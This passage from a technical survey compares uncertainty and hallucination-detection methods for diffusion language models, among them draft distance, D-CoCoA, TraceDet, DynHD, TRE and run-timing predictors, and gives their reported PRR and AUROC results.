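To prove the bound, suppose the probabilities are right. A draft with probability $p$ is then wrong with probability $1-p$. No other completion is more probable than the draft, so $1-p$ is at most $1-p'$ for any completion with probability $p'$. In turn, $1-p'$ is at most $-\log p'$. The average of $-\log p'$ over the possible completions is the joint entropy of the hidden tokens, which is at most the sum of their separate entropies. That sum equals the expected loss on those tokens, and the factor $1/t$ in the training loss only makes this bound larger.

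However, the theorem is of little use for judging whether a particular answer is correct. It holds on average over texts and random maskings, and Vazhentsev and colleagues acknowledge that it gives no guarantee for a single output. If the model is miscalibrated, the bound gains an error term that nobody can calculate without knowing the true distribution.

The bound is also extremely loose. Draft distance can't exceed 1, while the loss that bounds it is a sum over tokens. LLaDA's perplexity of about 15 on Wikitext corresponds to a loss of 2.7 per token, or roughly 545 for a text of 200 tokens, so in that case the theorem adds no information about draft distance.

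The theorem also assumes that $y$ is a real text, but in use $y$ is the model's own output. In a version of the two-city language where "New York" has probability 0.6 and "Los Angeles" 0.4, a perfect model has a draft distance of 0.13, averaged over real texts and random maskings. This is below its loss of 0.67, as the theorem requires. But when the model generates greedily, its first draft and final text are both "New York", so the draft distance is 0 even though "Los Angeles" would have been right 40% of the time. The product of the commit-time probabilities is 0.6, which does reflect the uncertainty. Support for using draft distance as a confidence signal therefore has to come from experiments.

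### What the combinations add

Draft distance is more useful in combination. D-CoCoA-L multiplies the negative commit-time score by draft distance, computed separately for each block, so an answer counts as doubtful if its tokens had low probabilities and its meaning kept changing. Its mean PRRs over the eight datasets compare with those of the commit-time score and two sampling methods as follows:

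| Score | Extra work | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream | ReFusion | DiffusionGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit-time score | none | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| D-CoCoA-L | comparing drafts | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Kernel language entropy | sampling | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| CoCoA, random-masking likelihood | sampling and scoring passes | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.36 | – |

D-CoCoA-L adds about a hundredth as much running time as the sampling methods, because a small model makes the comparisons and the diffusion model does no extra computation. On LLaDA-1.5, it added 0.2 trillion operations per TriviaQA question and 3.9 trillion per GSM8K problem.

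For most models, the commit-time score alone performs nearly as well as D-CoCoA-L. D-CoCoA-L improves on it by 0.02 on LLaDA-1.5 and 0.01 on ReFusion, and does slightly worse on DiffusionGemma. Dream gains 0.08, but about two fifths of that comes from MMLU, where implementation differences seem to affect the scores. Without MMLU, Dream's mean still rises from 0.36 to 0.42, mostly because of translation. On LLaDA-1.5's GSM8K answers, multiplying by draft distance lowers PRR from 0.30 to 0.23.

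A variant called D-CoCoA-G uses the random-masking likelihood per token, the number of steps and the draft distance of the whole answer. It did no better than the commit-time score on LLaDA-1.5 (0.33) and worse on ReFusion (0.26), but it reached 0.47 on Dream. On DiffusionGemma, where it had to use the commit-time score instead of the likelihood, it reached 0.34.

For anyone willing to generate extra samples, a few may be enough. Vazhentsev and colleagues replaced half of the draft distance in D-CoCoA-L with disagreement between the answer and extra samples. On LLaDA-1.5, one sample raised the mean PRR from 0.35 to 0.37, two raised it to 0.38, and ten also gave 0.38.

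### Detectors that learn from the denoising record

A detector can also learn to recognise doubtful runs from labelled examples. Chang and colleagues' TraceDet trains a small network on the entropies at each denoising step and selects the most informative steps. In *DynHD*, Qian, Tan and colleagues (2026) object that padding dilutes the entropy signal and that a few selected steps miss the overall trend.

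The DynHD detector first drops the padding. At each step, it records the mean entropy of the remaining tokens, the highest entropy, and the mean of the few highest. It learns from correct answers how these values normally develop for a given question, and it flags runs that depart from that pattern. In wrong answers, entropy often stops falling near the end or rises again.

Weng, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, drop the training altogether. If $C_t$ is the set of positions that the software commits at step $t$, and $H_i(z_t)$ is the entropy at position $i$, their score is

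$$\text{TRE} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{t}{T} \sum_{i \in C_t} H_i(z_t).$$

TRE is closely related to the commit-time score, but it uses the entropy of each distribution instead of the probability of the chosen token. High values mean low confidence, and late steps count more. TRE also sums the values instead of averaging them, so longer answers tend to look riskier.

Both teams used TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and CommonsenseQA (multiple choice), with 64 and 128 denoising steps. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers for DynHD, and its grades matched human judgments 94% of the time. The average AUROCs were:

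| Method | Labelled answers needed | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | no | 0.549 | – |
| Length-normalised entropy | no | 0.578 | – |
| Semantic entropy | no | 0.559 | 0.628 |
| TraceDet | yes | 0.720 | 0.808 |
| DynHD | yes | 0.842 | 0.843 |
| TRE | no | 0.827 | 0.811 |

TRE nearly matches DynHD, although the results come from separate papers. The margins over perplexity and entropy are large, but neither team included a commit-time score among its baselines, and that would have been a much harder one to beat. An experiment by Weng and colleagues suggests that most of TRE's strength comes from reading the entropy at the moment of commitment:

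| Entropy used, on LLaDA | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All positions | 0.640 | 0.709 | 0.757 |
| Positions already visible | 0.539 | 0.840 | 0.602 |
| Positions being committed, equal weight for all steps | 0.811 | 0.851 | 0.790 |
| TRE | 0.822 | 0.856 | 0.790 |

The extra weight on late steps makes almost no difference. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that entropy can't detect errors that the model makes with certainty.

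Vazhentsev and colleagues did compare the trained detectors with the commit-time score, and the advantage mostly disappeared. They trained TraceDet and DynHD on up to 1,000 labelled answers from the same dataset as the test questions:

| Mean PRR | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream | ReFusion | DiffusionGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit-time score | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| TraceDet | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
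| DynHD | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.31 |

DynHD also no longer beat TraceDet, even on TriviaQA, where its PRR on LLaDA-1.5 was 0.30 against TraceDet's 0.42. Padding may explain this. When Qian and colleagues left the padding in, DynHD's average AUROC on LLaDA dropped from 0.842 to about 0.755, close to TraceDet's 0.720. Vazhentsev and colleagues allowed only 20 tokens for a TriviaQA answer, which leaves much less padding to remove. The two studies also used different measures and grading, so their results don't strictly contradict each other.

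Users with labelled answers may do better with TAD, a detector that wasn't designed for diffusion models. It learns from the model's attention weights and token probabilities, and its mean PRRs on the four models were 0.37, 0.38, 0.43 and 0.43. The last average leaves out MMLU.

Another drawback of trained detectors is that their performance depends on the questions they were trained on. When Qian and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another, AUROC averaged 0.729 for DynHD and 0.663 for TraceDet. DynHD transferred well from TriviaQA to HotpotQA (0.854), but reached only 0.654 from HotpotQA to CommonsenseQA. TRE has no detector to retrain, and its lowest AUROC across its twelve settings was 0.750. The transfer tests all involved short answers to factual or commonsense questions, so it is unknown how well the detectors would transfer to summaries or mathematics.

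Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeMTS*, argue that earlier methods lose information by summarising the entropies over either steps or tokens. Their detector uses the full grid of entropies across steps and tokens, and models how uncertainty at one token spreads to others. It outperformed existing detectors on two models and three benchmarks, but it too needs labelled answers, and it also needs access to the model's internal representations.

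### Can one run predict the others?

*From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models* (Amador Díaz López, 2026) tests whether disagreement among repeated runs can be predicted from a single run. If so, a single run would provide much of what sampling offers with a fraction of the compute. The base and instruction-tuned versions of LLaDA and Dream each answered 100 questions from each of four benchmarks 20 times, for a total of 32,000 runs.

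For each run, he recorded what share of the final answer's tokens was in place a quarter, half, three quarters and nine tenths of the way through. A simple classifier used these four numbers from one run to predict whether the other 19 would give more than one answer. Its AUROC was 0.854, compared with 0.753 for a classifier given only the model and the benchmark. Predicting from the final answers of five runs gave 0.891, and adding the timing information raised that by 0.040.

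The timing contains no probabilities, but it depends on them if the decoder commits confident tokens first. A one-token answer that appears late is then one that had lower confidence than the tokens committed before it. The link between timing and disagreement was much weaker for answers of several tokens than for the full sample, and on GSM8K it was indistinguishable from zero. The evidence for the method is therefore weakest on long solutions, where repeated sampling takes the most compute.

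Settling early predicts agreement between runs much better than settling late predicts disagreement. At least 18 of the 20 runs agreed in 418 of the 419 combinations of model and question where the answer settled early by the study's main measure, and in 1,013 of the 1,181 where it settled later.

Amador Díaz López warns that agreement between runs doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Of the cases where the answer settled early and the runs agreed, 78 (19%) had a wrong answer.

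His totals imply a larger problem for sampling. Those 78 cases make up 13.4% of the wrong majority answers, so the majority was wrong about 580 times. The runs gave more than one answer in only 256 cases. Even if the majority was wrong in all 256, all 20 runs agreed on the wrong answer in at least 320 others, and no measure of disagreement among final answers could have flagged those.
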